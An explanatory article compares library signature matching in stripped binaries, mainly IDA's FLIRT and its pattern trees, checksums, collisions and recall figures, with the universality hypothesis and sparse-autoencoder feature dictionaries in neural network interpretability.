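# Library signature matching in binaries and the universality of features across neural networks

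## Library code in programs and recurring features in neural networks

Reverse engineers study programs for which they have no source code. They work from the binary, the machine code that a processor runs, to find out what it does, such as whether a file is malicious or where a product has a security hole. Much of this code comes from libraries rather than from the program's author. Libraries are collections of ready-made functions for tasks such as copying memory or comparing two pieces of text, and the same functions appear in many programs. Library signature matching identifies these functions automatically. The maker of a tool stores a pattern, called a signature, for each known library function, and the tool searches a new binary for those patterns and names every function that matches. The best-known system is FLIRT, which is part of IDA, a disassembler that turns machine code into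 instructions a person can read. FLIRT has been in IDA since 1996, according to *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0* by Hex-Rays, the company behind IDA.

Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar aim for neural networks. Its researchers try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, which computations produce its behaviour. They have no source code either, and an explanation of one network may not apply to another. But separately trained networks seem to develop similar internal parts. If they do so reliably, researchers could describe each part once, store a way to recognise it, and spend their time on whatever is new in each network. Whether this would work depends on why parts recur in programs and in networks, and on how much researchers can learn from a match.

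### How a program loses its names

Programmers write source code in which functions and variables have names that other people can understand. A compiler translates this text into machine code. The processor locates everything by address, so it doesn't need the names. Trellix's *No symbols?*, a security company's guide for malware analysts, therefore describes the translation as lossy. Developers can keep the names, known as symbols, in the binary or in a separate file to help with debugging. Removing them from the binary produces a stripped binary. Malware authors usually strip their files, which makes them smaller and harder to analyze, but stripping is also standard practice for ordinary software.

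*SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on using language models to turn binaries back into source code, shows one piece of code before and after stripping. Before stripping, it contains functions named deadlock, increment_cycle_stats and change_victim, from which a reader can guess that a database is looking for tasks that block one another. Afterwards, the reader sees sub_FFB80 and sub_100390, which are placeholders generated by the analysis tool.

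*BinCoFer* (2025), a paper on detecting reused code, defines a third-party library as reusable code written by other individuals or organisations. The build connects a program to its libraries at the linking stage, when it joins the pieces of the program together. With dynamic linking, the program file holds only a reference to the library, and the operating system loads the library from a separate file at run time. Static linking copies the library's code into the program file.

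*Unveiling RIFT* (Microsoft, 2025) illustrates how much library code static linking can leave an analyst to sort through. It compares two versions of a small program that downloads data from a website and saves it to disk. One was compiled in C++ with dynamic linking, the other in Rust, a language whose programs usually link statically. The C++ version had fewer than 100 functions and was less than 20 kilobytes, while the Rust version had almost 10,000 functions and was more than 3 megabytes. Static linking may not explain the whole gap, since the versions also differ in language. But the program does so little that its author can have written hardly any of the Rust version's functions.

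Stripping can even obscure how many functions there are. In CUJO AI's *Reverse Engineering Go Binaries with Ghidra*, a security firm compiled a program in the language Go that prints a single greeting. It contained 1,790 functions. After stripping, Ghidra, a free analysis tool from the US National Security Agency, found only 1,139 of them. (Go happens to leave a table in the binary from which a script can restore the names. When the firm searched a stripped C program for the name of its main function, the name was gone.)

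Trellix divides the code in a binary into runtime code, which belongs to the programming language, library code, and user code, which the program's author wrote. Analysts mostly want to read the user code, which is also the hardest to find names for. An analyst faced with thousands of unnamed functions may run out of time and move on to another file, leaving the first unexamined.

### Neurons, features and dictionaries

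A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and then usually applies a simple step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, by adjusting them until the network does well on its training data. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call each output coordinate of a layer a neuron, and its value for a given input its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of values at a layer. A layer with *d* neurons produces a list of *d* numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space.

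A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in a photograph. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the network's activation space. The further the activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Features are hard to define strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting every function of the input as a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that networks have discovered but people haven't. They leaned towards properties to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. The circularity matters when asking whether features recur across networks, because a property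 that only one network represents would hardly qualify as a feature. Defining a feature simply as a direction that represents a property doesn't assume that features recur.

Some neurons respond to a single feature. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, so one active feature makes others look slightly active. Elhage and colleagues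 argue that a network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features, red, green and blue. Let red have the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which puts them as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. An input with red at strength 0.8 and green at strength 0.6 then gives the activation

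0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.52).

Neither of the two numbers on the right means "red" or "green". To read a feature back, one can multiply the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. This gives 0.5 for red, 0.2 for green and −0.7 for blue. A ReLU correctly sets the blue reading to zero, but interference has pulled the red and green readings below their true strengths. Strengths of 1.0 for red, 0.8 for green and 0.2 for blue would also have produced the same activation, so choosing between the two sets of strengths requires the assumption of sparsity. If at most two colours can be present, and none in a negative amount, the only possible answer is 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green.

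This example supplies the three directions in advance. In a trained network, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out, the features are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them. One common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small additional network. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths *h*₁ to *h*ₘ, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

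*h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*,

where each *d* is a direction from a learned dictionary and *b* is a constant. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original while keeping the number of active entries small. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call each entry, with its strength and its direction, a latent. They reserve "feature" for the property of the model that a latent may capture. The distinction is easy to lose sight of, since an SAE always returns latents, whether or not the network uses anything that corresponds to them. SAEs now exist for fairly large models: McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

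A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car neuron that uses earlier features to detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which is another example of superposition.

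### The universality hypothesis

The car circuit comes from an essay that proposed three claims about neural networks, all of which it described as speculative. Two are that features are the basic units of networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). All four also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Some low-level features appeared again when the training images came from Places365 instead of the usual ImageNet. This evidence covers only simple visual features, and the essay leaves open whether most features recur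 in this way.

It also explains why correlation between neurons would not show that two networks had learned the same feature. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same pictures, yet they are different features. A proper test would first establish what a given feature is, then find the same feature in many models. For circuits, it would also have to find the same pattern of weights between the features in each model. Earlier work on "convergent learning" had found correlated neurons and similar representations in different networks. Olah and colleagues considered these findings suggestive but open to other explanations.

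How interpretability research should proceed depends on whether the universality hypothesis is true. If it were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The essay also allows for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and others do not. The comparison with library code is most useful in that case, since no program consists of library code alone.

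### A network as a compiled program

In June 2022 Chris Olah, the essay's lead author, made the comparison with software explicit. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* matched the parts of a compiled program with those of a network as follows.

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
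| Memory (the program's state) | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The argument behind the table starts from the fact that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them out. Programs have the same problem, but people can understand them because the code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. But a line such as *y* = *x* + 5 means nothing unless the reader knows what *x* and *y* stand for, so a reverse engineer has to divide the computer's memory into variables and find out what each one holds. Olah concludes that the corresponding step for networks is to split activations into pieces that one can understand separately, and that this is arguably the central task of the field. Memory layouts usually help reverse engineers because most bytes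 hold a single thing. Neurons would help in the same way if each stood for one feature, but polysemantic neurons stand for several.

As the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, software goes from a design to source code to a binary, while training goes directly from an objective to parameters, without source code in between. This is a serious difference for signature matching. When a tool labels a function, it restores a name that a programmer gave it. Nobody named the parts of a network, so any label is a researcher's hypothesis about what the part does.

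Olah expected interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, which people do manage to do. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) describes how they do it, based on a call between Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Nanda was surprised to learn that experts rarely try to turn a whole program back into source code. They look for the part that matters to them and leave most of the rest alone. Beginners follow every value from one place to the next, whereas experts make an educated guess about what the program is doing and look for a few facts that would confirm it or rule it out.

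Such guesses often start from a motif, a pattern that occurs only in particular contexts. Yona's example is a program that handles images. Multiplication of floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part) is rare in most code but common in decompression. If the code that reads an image calls a block full of such multiplications, the block very probably decompresses the image. The call alone would be weak evidence, but it is strong when combined with the motif and the expert's knowledge of image files. Yona also stressed that compilers, libraries and operating systems fill a binary with standard code, which the analyst has to sift out to find the code specific to the program.

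Nanda drew a research plan from the conversation. Researchers would train a small model to show some behaviour, identify the circuit responsible, extract its "fingerprints", and scan a real network for them. This is close to signature matching, but Nanda would treat a hit only as non-rigorous evidence, while an analyst expects a library signature to be much more reliable. The plan rests on one conversation with one practitioner, and Nanda says he had already been thinking along these lines.

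The notes also record what Nanda calls a big disanalogy between software and neural networks. The way a program represents its inputs is mostly standard and easy to find. An image, for example, has a height and a width, and the usual operations on it are well known. Finding the representations in a network is hard and laborious. A reverse engineer can therefore start looking for motifs almost at once, while an interpretability researcher first has to find the units in which a motif could appear.

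### Copying and convergence

Library functions recur because people copy them. Someone wrote the function once, and every program that links it statically contains a compiled copy. The copies can still look different. Trellix compared AcidRain and AcidPour, two malicious programs that wipe devices, and found that most of the code they share comes from the C library uClibc or a close relative of it. One program targets MIPS processors and the other x86 processors, whose machine instructions are different, and this made the overlap harder to see. Even so, the common origin is a fact about the two files, and with the symbols for the right version of the library and the right processor an analyst can establish it. (It says little about who wrote the malware, as Trellix cautions, since anyone can use the library.)

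Two networks trained from different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices of a training run, have no such common origin. They may share a design and training data, but no part of one is copied from the other. If they end up with similar features, it is because similar pressures made them converge. How closely the features match has to be measured, and it could vary from one feature to another.

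Convergence also rules out the simplest search, which is to look for a stored list of weights or coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to a network's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and undo it in the weights that follow. The network would behave exactly as before, but all the numbers in the embeddings would be different. Two networks that compute the same thing therefore need not contain the same numbers, so a stored list would fail to match where a stored string of bytes would succeed. Layers with a step such as ReLU allow less freedom, because the step makes individual neurons special and encourages features to line up with them, but nothing determines which neuron represents which feature.

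Fine-tuned models are the exception. A developer takes a finished base model and trains it further, for instance to turn it into a chat assistant, so the new parameters descend from the old ones, much as a patched program descends from an earlier version. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release includes, for every SAE trained on a base Gemma 3 model, a version fine-tuned for the chat model. Starting from the base model's dictionary makes sense if much of it still applies after fine-tuning, and adjusting it makes sense if some of it does not. This design decision treats the two models as related, which would be out of place for two separate training runs, but it doesn't measure how much of the dictionary still applies.

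### Four conditions for a catalogue of known parts

Signature matching saves work because library code meets four conditions: the same units recur across programs, a tool can recognise them with little computation, a match justifies its label, and recognising the known units leaves a smaller remainder that is worth reading. A catalogue of neural network features or circuits would have to meet the same conditions, and it could meet only some of them.

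Library code recurs across programs because it is copied into them. The universality hypothesis holds that features recur across neural networks, and it need not hold completely. A catalogue of features that covered only part of each network could still be worth the effort of building, as long as researchers knew which part.

Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* lists minimal use of processor time and memory among FLIRT's design constraints. The tool compares stored patterns with the bytes in the file, without running the program or analyzing what it does. Features in neural networks cannot be compared as directly. A researcher typically must first run the network on many inputs and then train an SAE on the resulting activations. That SAE may also divide features differently from the one used to build the catalogue. Suvorikova and colleagues describe how one feature can be split across several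 latents, or how a more specific latent can absorb part of a general one. In either case, the entries in two dictionaries do not correspond one to one.

Hex-Rays considers a false match, where a function gets the wrong name, worse than a missed match, where a known function stays unnamed. The reason is that an analyst who trusts a name will probably not read the function behind it. A correct match is valuable because the same code in the same surroundings does the same thing, so anything people know about the library function also applies to the copy.

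A match between two latents is harder to interpret. One can compare their directions, the inputs on which they are active, the change in the network's output when each is removed, or the descriptions that people or language models have written for them. Suvorikova and colleagues show that these measures can disagree, and prove that the first two can disagree completely. Two latents can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or have directions at right angles but rise and fall together on every input. These constructed cases do not show how often real latents behave this way, but they do show that agreement on one measure does not guarantee agreement on another. Shi and colleagues note that a feature people can describe well need not be one that the network uses. They also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored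 close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Passing only such evaluations would therefore be weak evidence for a catalogue's labels, even before any matching.

The analyst hopes to learn something new from the code that remains once the library functions are identified. Hex-Rays counts the hours spent isolating library functions as lost, since they bring no new knowledge about the program. Naming those functions also makes the functions that call them easier to understand. Hex-Rays compares this to a crossword, where every letter filled in makes the next word easier to guess. Sometimes the library code is itself the target, as when an analyst wants to know whether a program contains a vulnerable version of some library. But usually the distinction between library code and user code reflects a division of labour, in which some people wrote the library for general use and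 others wrote the rest for this particular program. Training a neural network involves no such division. The features that many networks share may include the ones a researcher is worried about, and those that only one network has may be accidents of its training run.

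## How FLIRT recognises a library function

Hex-Rays gives several reasons why a disassembler in the 1990s could not have recognised library code by comparing the program byte by byte with a copy of every library. All versions of all libraries from all compiler vendors would have filled tens of gigabytes, when users could not spare even a few hundred megabytes for a disassembler. A brute-force search through that much code would have been far too slow. Copyright can also prevent the maker of a disassembler from distributing other companies' libraries.

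FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology) stores only a few facts about each function. Its first version, in IDA 3.6, covered C and C++ libraries. It gave each recognised function a name and sometimes a comment, but did not describe the function's arguments or behaviour. The documented examples come from 16-bit DOS and OS/2 programs, but IDA still matches patterns in essentially the same way.

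### Bytes that change from one program to the next

A checksum is a short number computed from a longer stretch of bytes, and it almost always changes if the bytes change. FLIRT can't recognise library functions just by storing each one's name, length and checksum in a table and looking up the functions of an unknown program there, because copies of the same function usually differ in a few places.

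Most of the differences come from addresses. When a compiler translates a function that calls another one, the other function's address isn't yet fixed, so the compiler writes zeros in its place and records the position in a separate table. In one of Hex-Rays' examples, a call to the memory-allocation function _farmalloc becomes the byte 9A (bytes are written as two hexadecimal digits), which is the instruction for a "far" call, followed by four zero bytes. The linker later replaces the zeros with an address that depends on what else is in the program, though some addresses stay open until the operating system loads the program. Hex-Rays calls these changeable bytes variant bytes. A change in just one of them changes the checksum of the whole function.

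Some linkers also change bytes that aren't part of an address. They replace a far call, which begins with the byte 9A, with three shorter instructions that begin with 90, 0E and E8. The replacement does the same thing in the same five bytes, but a comparison that skipped only the address would fail because the 9A is gone. Several of the published sample patterns have five-byte gaps, long enough to cover a whole far call, which may be how FLIRT handles the substitution.

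### From 32 bytes to a name

FLIRT describes each function by a pattern of its first 32 bytes, in which the bytes that can vary are masked. A masked position matches any byte. If a function is shorter than 32 bytes, masked positions fill the rest of the pattern. The DOS function _setdta, for example, has only 14 bytes, so the other 18 positions are masked. IDA checks at each byte of the program whether a known library function could start there.

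Comparing every pattern with every position in the program would still take a long time. FLIRT therefore arranges the patterns in a tree, in which functions that begin with the same bytes share a branch. Four of the functions in Hex-Rays' documentation form this small tree:

```
55 8B EC
├── 0E FF 76 04 ...          _registerbgidriver
└── 1E
    ├── 07 8A 66 04 ...      _biosdisk
    └── B4
        ├── 1A C5 56 04 ...  _setdta
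        └── 2F CD 21 06 ...  _findfirst
```

All four functions start with 55 8B EC, a common opening that sets up the function's working memory. If the program has different bytes at the position being checked, IDA can rule out all four at once. If it has these three, IDA uses the next byte to choose between the branches 0E and 1E, and continues this way down to a single leaf. The number of comparisons at each position grows logarithmically with the number of functions, so doubling the library adds roughly one more comparison. The tree also saves memory because it stores the shared bytes once.

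Two functions can have the same first 32 bytes and end up in the same leaf, as do _chmod, which changes a file's permissions, and _access, which tests them. To tell them apart, FLIRT uses a CRC16, a checksum with 65,536 possible values. It starts at byte 33 and stops just before the next variant byte, so the linker cannot affect the result. The length of this stretch differs between functions, so the signature file records it along with the checksum. The stretch is 20 bytes long for _chmod, with checksum 5F33, and 18 bytes long for _access, with checksum 9A62. If byte 33 is itself a variant byte, there are no bytes to checksum, though Hex-Rays reports that this is rare.

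The checksum doesn't distinguish _tolower from _toupper, which convert letters to lower and upper case. It covers only the three bytes between the pattern and the next variant byte, and these are the same in both functions, so both have the checksum 41CB. FLIRT then searches the later bytes for a position where the two functions differ. It finds one 12 bytes after the end of the checksummed stretch, where _tolower has 00 and _toupper has FF, and stores the position and both values.

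Even this fails for _strlwr and _strupr, which convert a string to lower and upper case. Their fixed bytes are identical. They differ only in the function they call, which is _tolower for the first and _toupper for the second, and the pattern masks that function's address. FLIRT therefore has to check which function is at the address. If IDA has already named that function _toupper, the caller must be _strupr.

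This last test makes the result for one function depend on the result for another. If IDA reaches _strupr before it has recognised _toupper, it postpones the decision until a second pass. This happens in only a few places in a program, so the second pass takes little time. But if IDA never recognises _toupper, it will not recognise _strupr either, which Hex-Rays calls a cascade failure.

Finally, some functions are identical in every respect that FLIRT can examine. Both _remove and _unlink delete a file, and their code is the same, including the functions they call. Hex-Rays calls these cases collisions and says they are frequent in standard libraries, especially those for C++. It suggests in its documentation that only artificial intelligence could resolve them. But even a perfect analysis of the function could not determine which name the programmer used. At best, the surrounding code might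 offer a hint. An analyst could still learn what the code does from either name, so the ambiguity is less serious than it may seem.

### Building a signature file

Creating signatures for IDA takes two stages. First, a parser reads the compiled library and writes a plain-text pattern file. Then a second program, sigmake, turns one or more pattern files into the compressed signature file that IDA loads. The original parser was called parselib. According to Hex-Rays' *Generate FLIRT signatures from libraries*, IDA now comes with a separate parser for each object-file format, such as pelf for the ELF files common on Linux. Supporting a new format requires a new parser but no change to sigmake.

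The resulting signature file is small. For version 2 of MFC, a Microsoft library for Windows programs, it contained 33,634 function names and took up 700 kilobytes after compression, or about 21 bytes per function. Names make up about 95% of a typical signature file before compression. On copyright, Hex-Rays says that the file contains no bytes from the original library except the names, because it stores the patterns in another form. Ďurfina and Kolář (2013) point out in *Generic Detection and Annotations of the Statically Linked Code* that outsiders cannot easily check this because the files are compressed. Ďurfina and Kolář built a similar system for their own decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into something like source code.

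When sigmake finds a collision, it writes the functions it cannot tell apart to a text file, in groups, and the person building the signatures edits that file. A plus sign in front of a function makes sigmake use its name for the whole group. A minus sign makes the name appear only as a comment, which is the recommended choice for anyone who isn't sure. If the person marks nothing, sigmake leaves out the entire group. When an analyst writing for Google Cloud made signatures from a small Go program, a script extracted 1,754 patterns and sigmake reported 18 collisions. The finished file had 1,718 patterns, 36 fewer, so it appears that each collision involved two functions and that the analyst kept neither.

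Signatures can also be made from programs that aren't libraries. Hex-Rays' *Generate FLIRT signatures from analyzed binaries (Makesig)* describes how an analyst who has worked out and named the functions in one release of a program can export them as signatures and apply them to the next release, as long as the developers haven't changed the compiler settings too much. IDA then labels the matching functions as library functions, even though their names may be the analyst's own interpretation, which can be wrong even when the match is correct. Because these names record a person's conclusions about the code, they are closer than library names to what a catalogue of neural network features would contain.

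IDA also has to select a signature file. The original design has a separate file for each compiler, because combining different compilers' libraries would produce more collisions. Before a C program reaches main(), where the programmer's own code begins, it runs startup code that came with the compiler. IDA compares the code at the program's entry point with a file of startup signatures. There is one such file for each type of executable, such as exe.sig for DOS programs. A match identifies the compiler, and with it the signature file to use for the rest of the program. The signature file also contains instructions for finding main(), so the analyst can skip the startup code. These instructions differ between compilers, and Hex-Rays had not found a way to generate them automatically.

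Identifying the compiler this way does not reveal which other libraries the program contains. Hex-Rays' *Overview* describes a newer tool for this, IDA Feeds, which tries a large collection of signature files on the program and suggests the ones that match.

### Accepting missed matches

Hex-Rays' preference for missed matches over false ones affects short functions most. Consider a function that does nothing except return zero:

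```
push bp
mov  bp, sp
xor  ax, ax
pop  bp
ret
```

Many unrelated functions could compile to exactly these instructions. One might report that an operation succeeded, and another that a list is empty. Including one of them in a signature file would do more harm than good, because IDA would give its library name to all the others, including those the program's author wrote.

FLIRT excludes functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something outside themselves by name. The function above would be kept, since its five instructions are seven bytes long. The length rule excludes only the most extreme cases, and the people who build signature files have to discard the others.

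Leaving out all short functions would exclude some important ones. In the libraries of one Borland compiler for OS/2, Hex-Rays found 20 cases of functions that contain little more than a call or a jump to another function, including read() and write(). These can only be identified by the function they refer to, so FLIRT always stores that reference when a short function has one, and requires it for a match. IDA will miss some functions as a result, which Hex-Rays considers justified.

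C has a family of functions that classify characters, for instance as letters or digits, by looking them up in a table. Their code is too short to be distinctive, but the table is distinctive enough to identify them, so FLIRT stores a CRC16 of the table. This is an exception to the original rule that FLIRT examines only code.

Ďurfina and Kolář set a much stricter limit in their own system. It accepts a library module (one of the object files that make up the library) only if the module has at least 128 fixed bits, or 16 bytes' worth. With a lower minimum, they got too many false matches. Both limits are practical compromises, not derived from a theory of how distinctive code has to be, and a stricter limit always makes the tool ignore more genuine library functions.

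### What a match leaves unchecked

For _chmod, the pattern and the checksum together cover the first 52 bytes. Seven of the first 32 are masked, so a match depends on 45 bytes. FLIRT compares nothing after byte 52, so IDA would still name a function _chmod if it matched up to that point and then did something entirely different.

This can happen because FLIRT's tests are meant to tell known functions apart. When two functions in the library are too similar, sigmake looks for a difference between them and stops once it finds one. It never compares either function with code outside the library. Telling _chmod from _access is much easier than verifying that a function is a complete, unmodified copy of _chmod.

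Hex-Rays describes the current pattern file as containing patterns, names and references. Like FLIRT's format, the one that Ďurfina and Kolář designed starts with 32 bytes and a CRC16, but it adds the size of the module and all its remaining bits. A match on only the 32 bytes and the CRC16 can leave much of a module unchecked. In their example for MIPS processors, the pattern and checksum cover the first 40 of 116 bytes in the module with the C function printf, and 44 of 236 bytes for asprintf.

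A tool may store the additional information without comparing it. In Ďurfina and Kolář's system, the pattern file contains the remaining bits, but the finished signature keeps at most the position and value of one distinguishing bit, and only for modules that would otherwise be the same. The decompiler uses the size to help decide the order in which it tries the signatures. A match requires the first bits and the checksum to agree, plus the distinguishing bit or a reference where there is one. Checking the length would help, but it would miss changes that leave the length the same.

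One match can also name several functions. The printf module contains a second function, _printf_r, which begins 64 bytes after the module's start. Since the comparison covers only the first 40 bytes, the system can name _printf_r without comparing any of its code. Some FLIRT patterns also seem to span more than one function. In the pattern for _registerbgidriver, the instruction that ends a function comes at byte 16, and the bytes after it look like the beginning of the next function.

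These gaps matter less than one might expect because linkers copy library modules whole. It is very unlikely that 45 bytes of unrelated code would match _chmod by chance, so a match probably means that both came from the same library. The analyst can then assume that the rest of the function is the same too. Confidence in a match comes mostly from this assumption about its origin, and much less from the amount of code that FLIRT compares.

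The assumption can be wrong. A later version of the library might fix a security hole in a part of the function that the signature doesn't cover. IDA would give both versions the same name, so an analyst could not tell from the name whether the program was vulnerable. Someone could also deliberately modify a library function but leave its beginning intact. In both cases the name might still describe the function fairly, but an analyst who relied on it would miss the difference.

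Partial comparison is riskier for separately trained neural networks, because their features have no common origin. Two features that agree on the inputs a researcher has tried may still differ on others. To match a feature to a stored one, the researcher would need either a much more thorough comparison or separate evidence that features which agree in some respects usually agree in others.

Ďurfina and Kolář's system names each function it recognises and looks up the types of its arguments and results in a separate file, which can also suggest names for them. Before they added the suggested names, their decompiler showed a call that opens a file as var_8a9d = fopen("a.txt", arg_8a9b). Afterwards it showed file = fopen("a.txt", mode). The added information comes from the separate file rather than the program under analysis, so it is reliable only if the function really is fopen.

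### FLIRT 2.0

The original algorithm uses references in one direction, to identify a function from the functions it calls. For example, once IDA has recognised _toupper, it can identify _strupr as the function that calls it. FLIRT 2.0, introduced in IDA 9.5, also works in the opposite direction. According to Hex-Rays, the new signature format, version 11, records the references that a library function makes. When IDA recognises the function, it can also name the code and data those references point to.

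IDA can now name some of the short functions that the original algorithm had to leave out. A helper function of two or three instructions may look like hundreds of others, so a signature based on its bytes couldn't distinguish it. But if a known library function always calls that helper at a certain point, IDA can identify the helper from the position of the call.

With FLIRT 2.0, IDA can also name a library's global variables, tables and strings by following the references in the code it has matched. The first version of FLIRT named only functions, and according to an earlier edition of the Hex-Rays documentation, names for data were planned for "some time in the future".

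Naming by reference also makes a false match more harmful. If IDA gives a function the wrong name, the names it derives from that function's references will probably be wrong too. The original checks provide limited protection because the checksum stops at the first variant byte after the pattern. References are the main source of variant bytes, so most references beyond byte 32 lie outside the part of the function that FLIRT has compared. Unless the new format includes further checks, IDA can rely on the names it derives from these references only if the rest of the function is an unmodified copy of the library function.

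On ARM, MIPS and RISC-V, an instruction often packs an operation and part of an address into the same few bytes, so masking whole bytes would hide some bits that never change. Hex-Rays says that in version 11 the parsers record bit-level information about addresses for these processors. Ďurfina and Kolář's 2013 format similarly marks variable bits individually.

Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.3 Beta* listed FLIRT 2.0 as a highlight but put off the new signatures to a later test version. Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.5 Is Here* announced the release that introduced FLIRT 2.0 to users. That release was out by 9 November 2026, when Hex-Rays followed it with IDA Home 9.5, an edition for hobbyists.

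IDA 9.5 includes signatures in the new format for current versions of Microsoft's C and C++ runtime libraries and for glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Older signature files still work, but they contain no record of references, so IDA can use them to name only the functions they match. Converting an old file to version 11 doesn't add the references. To add them, someone has to run the parser on the original library again and build a new signature file.

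## How well signature matching works on real programs

FLIRT saves more work when more of a program is library code and when IDA recognises more of that code. Both proportions vary widely. Recognition depends mostly on whether someone has made signatures from the right build of the library.

### How much of a program is library code

When Hex-Rays introduced FLIRT, it reported that library functions made up, on average, half of the functions in real programs. In some programs, up to 95% of the functions called were standard library functions. A "Hello, world!" program built with one compiler contained 58 library functions and one function written by the programmer, main(). A medium-sized Windows program in C++ called between 1,000 and 2,500 library functions. Hex-Rays doesn't say how many programs it averaged, and it considered only C and C++ programs of the 1990s.

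The share is probably higher in Go and Rust, where static linking is usual. The Go program that prints a greeting and the small Rust downloader are almost entirely library code, but only because they do so little. If a programmer added 1,800 functions to the Go program's 1,790 without using more libraries, library code would make up only about half of it. Larger programs tend to use more libraries, so the share may not fall that far, but the two examples are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

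### What the analyst gains

Signature matching reduces the number of functions an analyst has to read. According to *Library Recognition Using FLIRT Signatures* in The IDA Pro Book, reverse engineers don't want to waste time on library functions whose behaviour is much easier to learn from a manual. Even a rough idea of what a function belongs to can help. For example, Hex-Rays notes that a C++ function that works with streams usually has nothing to do with a program's main algorithm, so the analyst can set it aside.

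Naming library functions also helps analysts understand the code that calls them. *Labeling Library Functions in Stripped Binaries* (Jacobson, Rosenblum and Miller, 2011) concentrates on functions that deal with the operating system. Most programs make requests to the operating system, known as system calls, through small library functions called wrappers. Once the wrappers have names, an analyst can see which of the program's own functions open files or use the network before reading any of them closely.

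A hypothetical program has 2,000 functions, half of them library code. A tool that recognises 90% of the library functions would name 900 functions and leave 1,100 for the analyst to read, which is 45% fewer than without the tool. If 1% of the tool's matches are wrong, but the wrong names all fall on library functions, the remaining 1,100 are the author's 1,000 functions and 100 library functions that the tool missed. About one in eleven of the functions the analyst reads will therefore be library code, and nothing distinguishes these from the author's functions.

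Nine of the 900 names are wrong, and they look just like the 891 correct ones. If each of the nine functions is called from five places, the program contains 45 misleading calls. A wrong name does more harm if it falls on a function written by the program's author, since those are the functions the analyst wants to read.

Evaluations usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's names that are right, which is 99% in this example. Recall is the share of the known functions that the tool names correctly, which is 891 out of 1,000, or 89%.

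### Tests with a different build of the library

In Hex-Rays' own small published test, FLIRT recognised every function in a "Hello, world!" program except one, which had a single instruction, and made no false matches. This shows that the method works when the signatures fit the program, but analysts often have to use signatures from a somewhat different build.

Jacobson and colleagues tested this case with glibc and version 6.0 of IDA Pro. They made signatures from one build of glibc, applied them to programs containing other builds, and counted how many wrappers IDA recognised. One set of tests used builds of the same source code made with four versions of the compiler GCC. Another used five releases of glibc, from 2.2.4 to 2.11.1. A third used almost the same release as packaged by four Linux distributions. They ran the same tests on unstrip, a tool they had extended to recognise wrappers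 by their behaviour.

| Difference between the builds | Recall of IDA Pro | Recall of unstrip |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | 61–79% | 90% |
| glibc release | 12–31% | 93–96% |
| Linux distribution | 20–34% | 84–87% |

IDA's precision was 100% in every test, so when a signature didn't fit, IDA left the function unnamed. Hex-Rays prefers this kind of error, but with a recall of 20%, the analyst of the hypothetical program would still have 1,800 functions to read.

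unstrip describes each wrapper by the system calls it makes and any fixed values it passes to them. It ignores their order, and it includes the system calls of any other wrappers that the function calls. The description can therefore stay the same when a compiler rearranges the code. It can also tolerate some changes to the library itself. The function accept, which accepts a network connection, makes one system call in glibc 2.2.4, named socketcall. In glibc 2.11.1 it makes three, because the developers added support for multithreading: socketcall twice and futex once. The old description accounts for two of these three calls. unstrip requires a match to account for at least half, so the old description is close enough.

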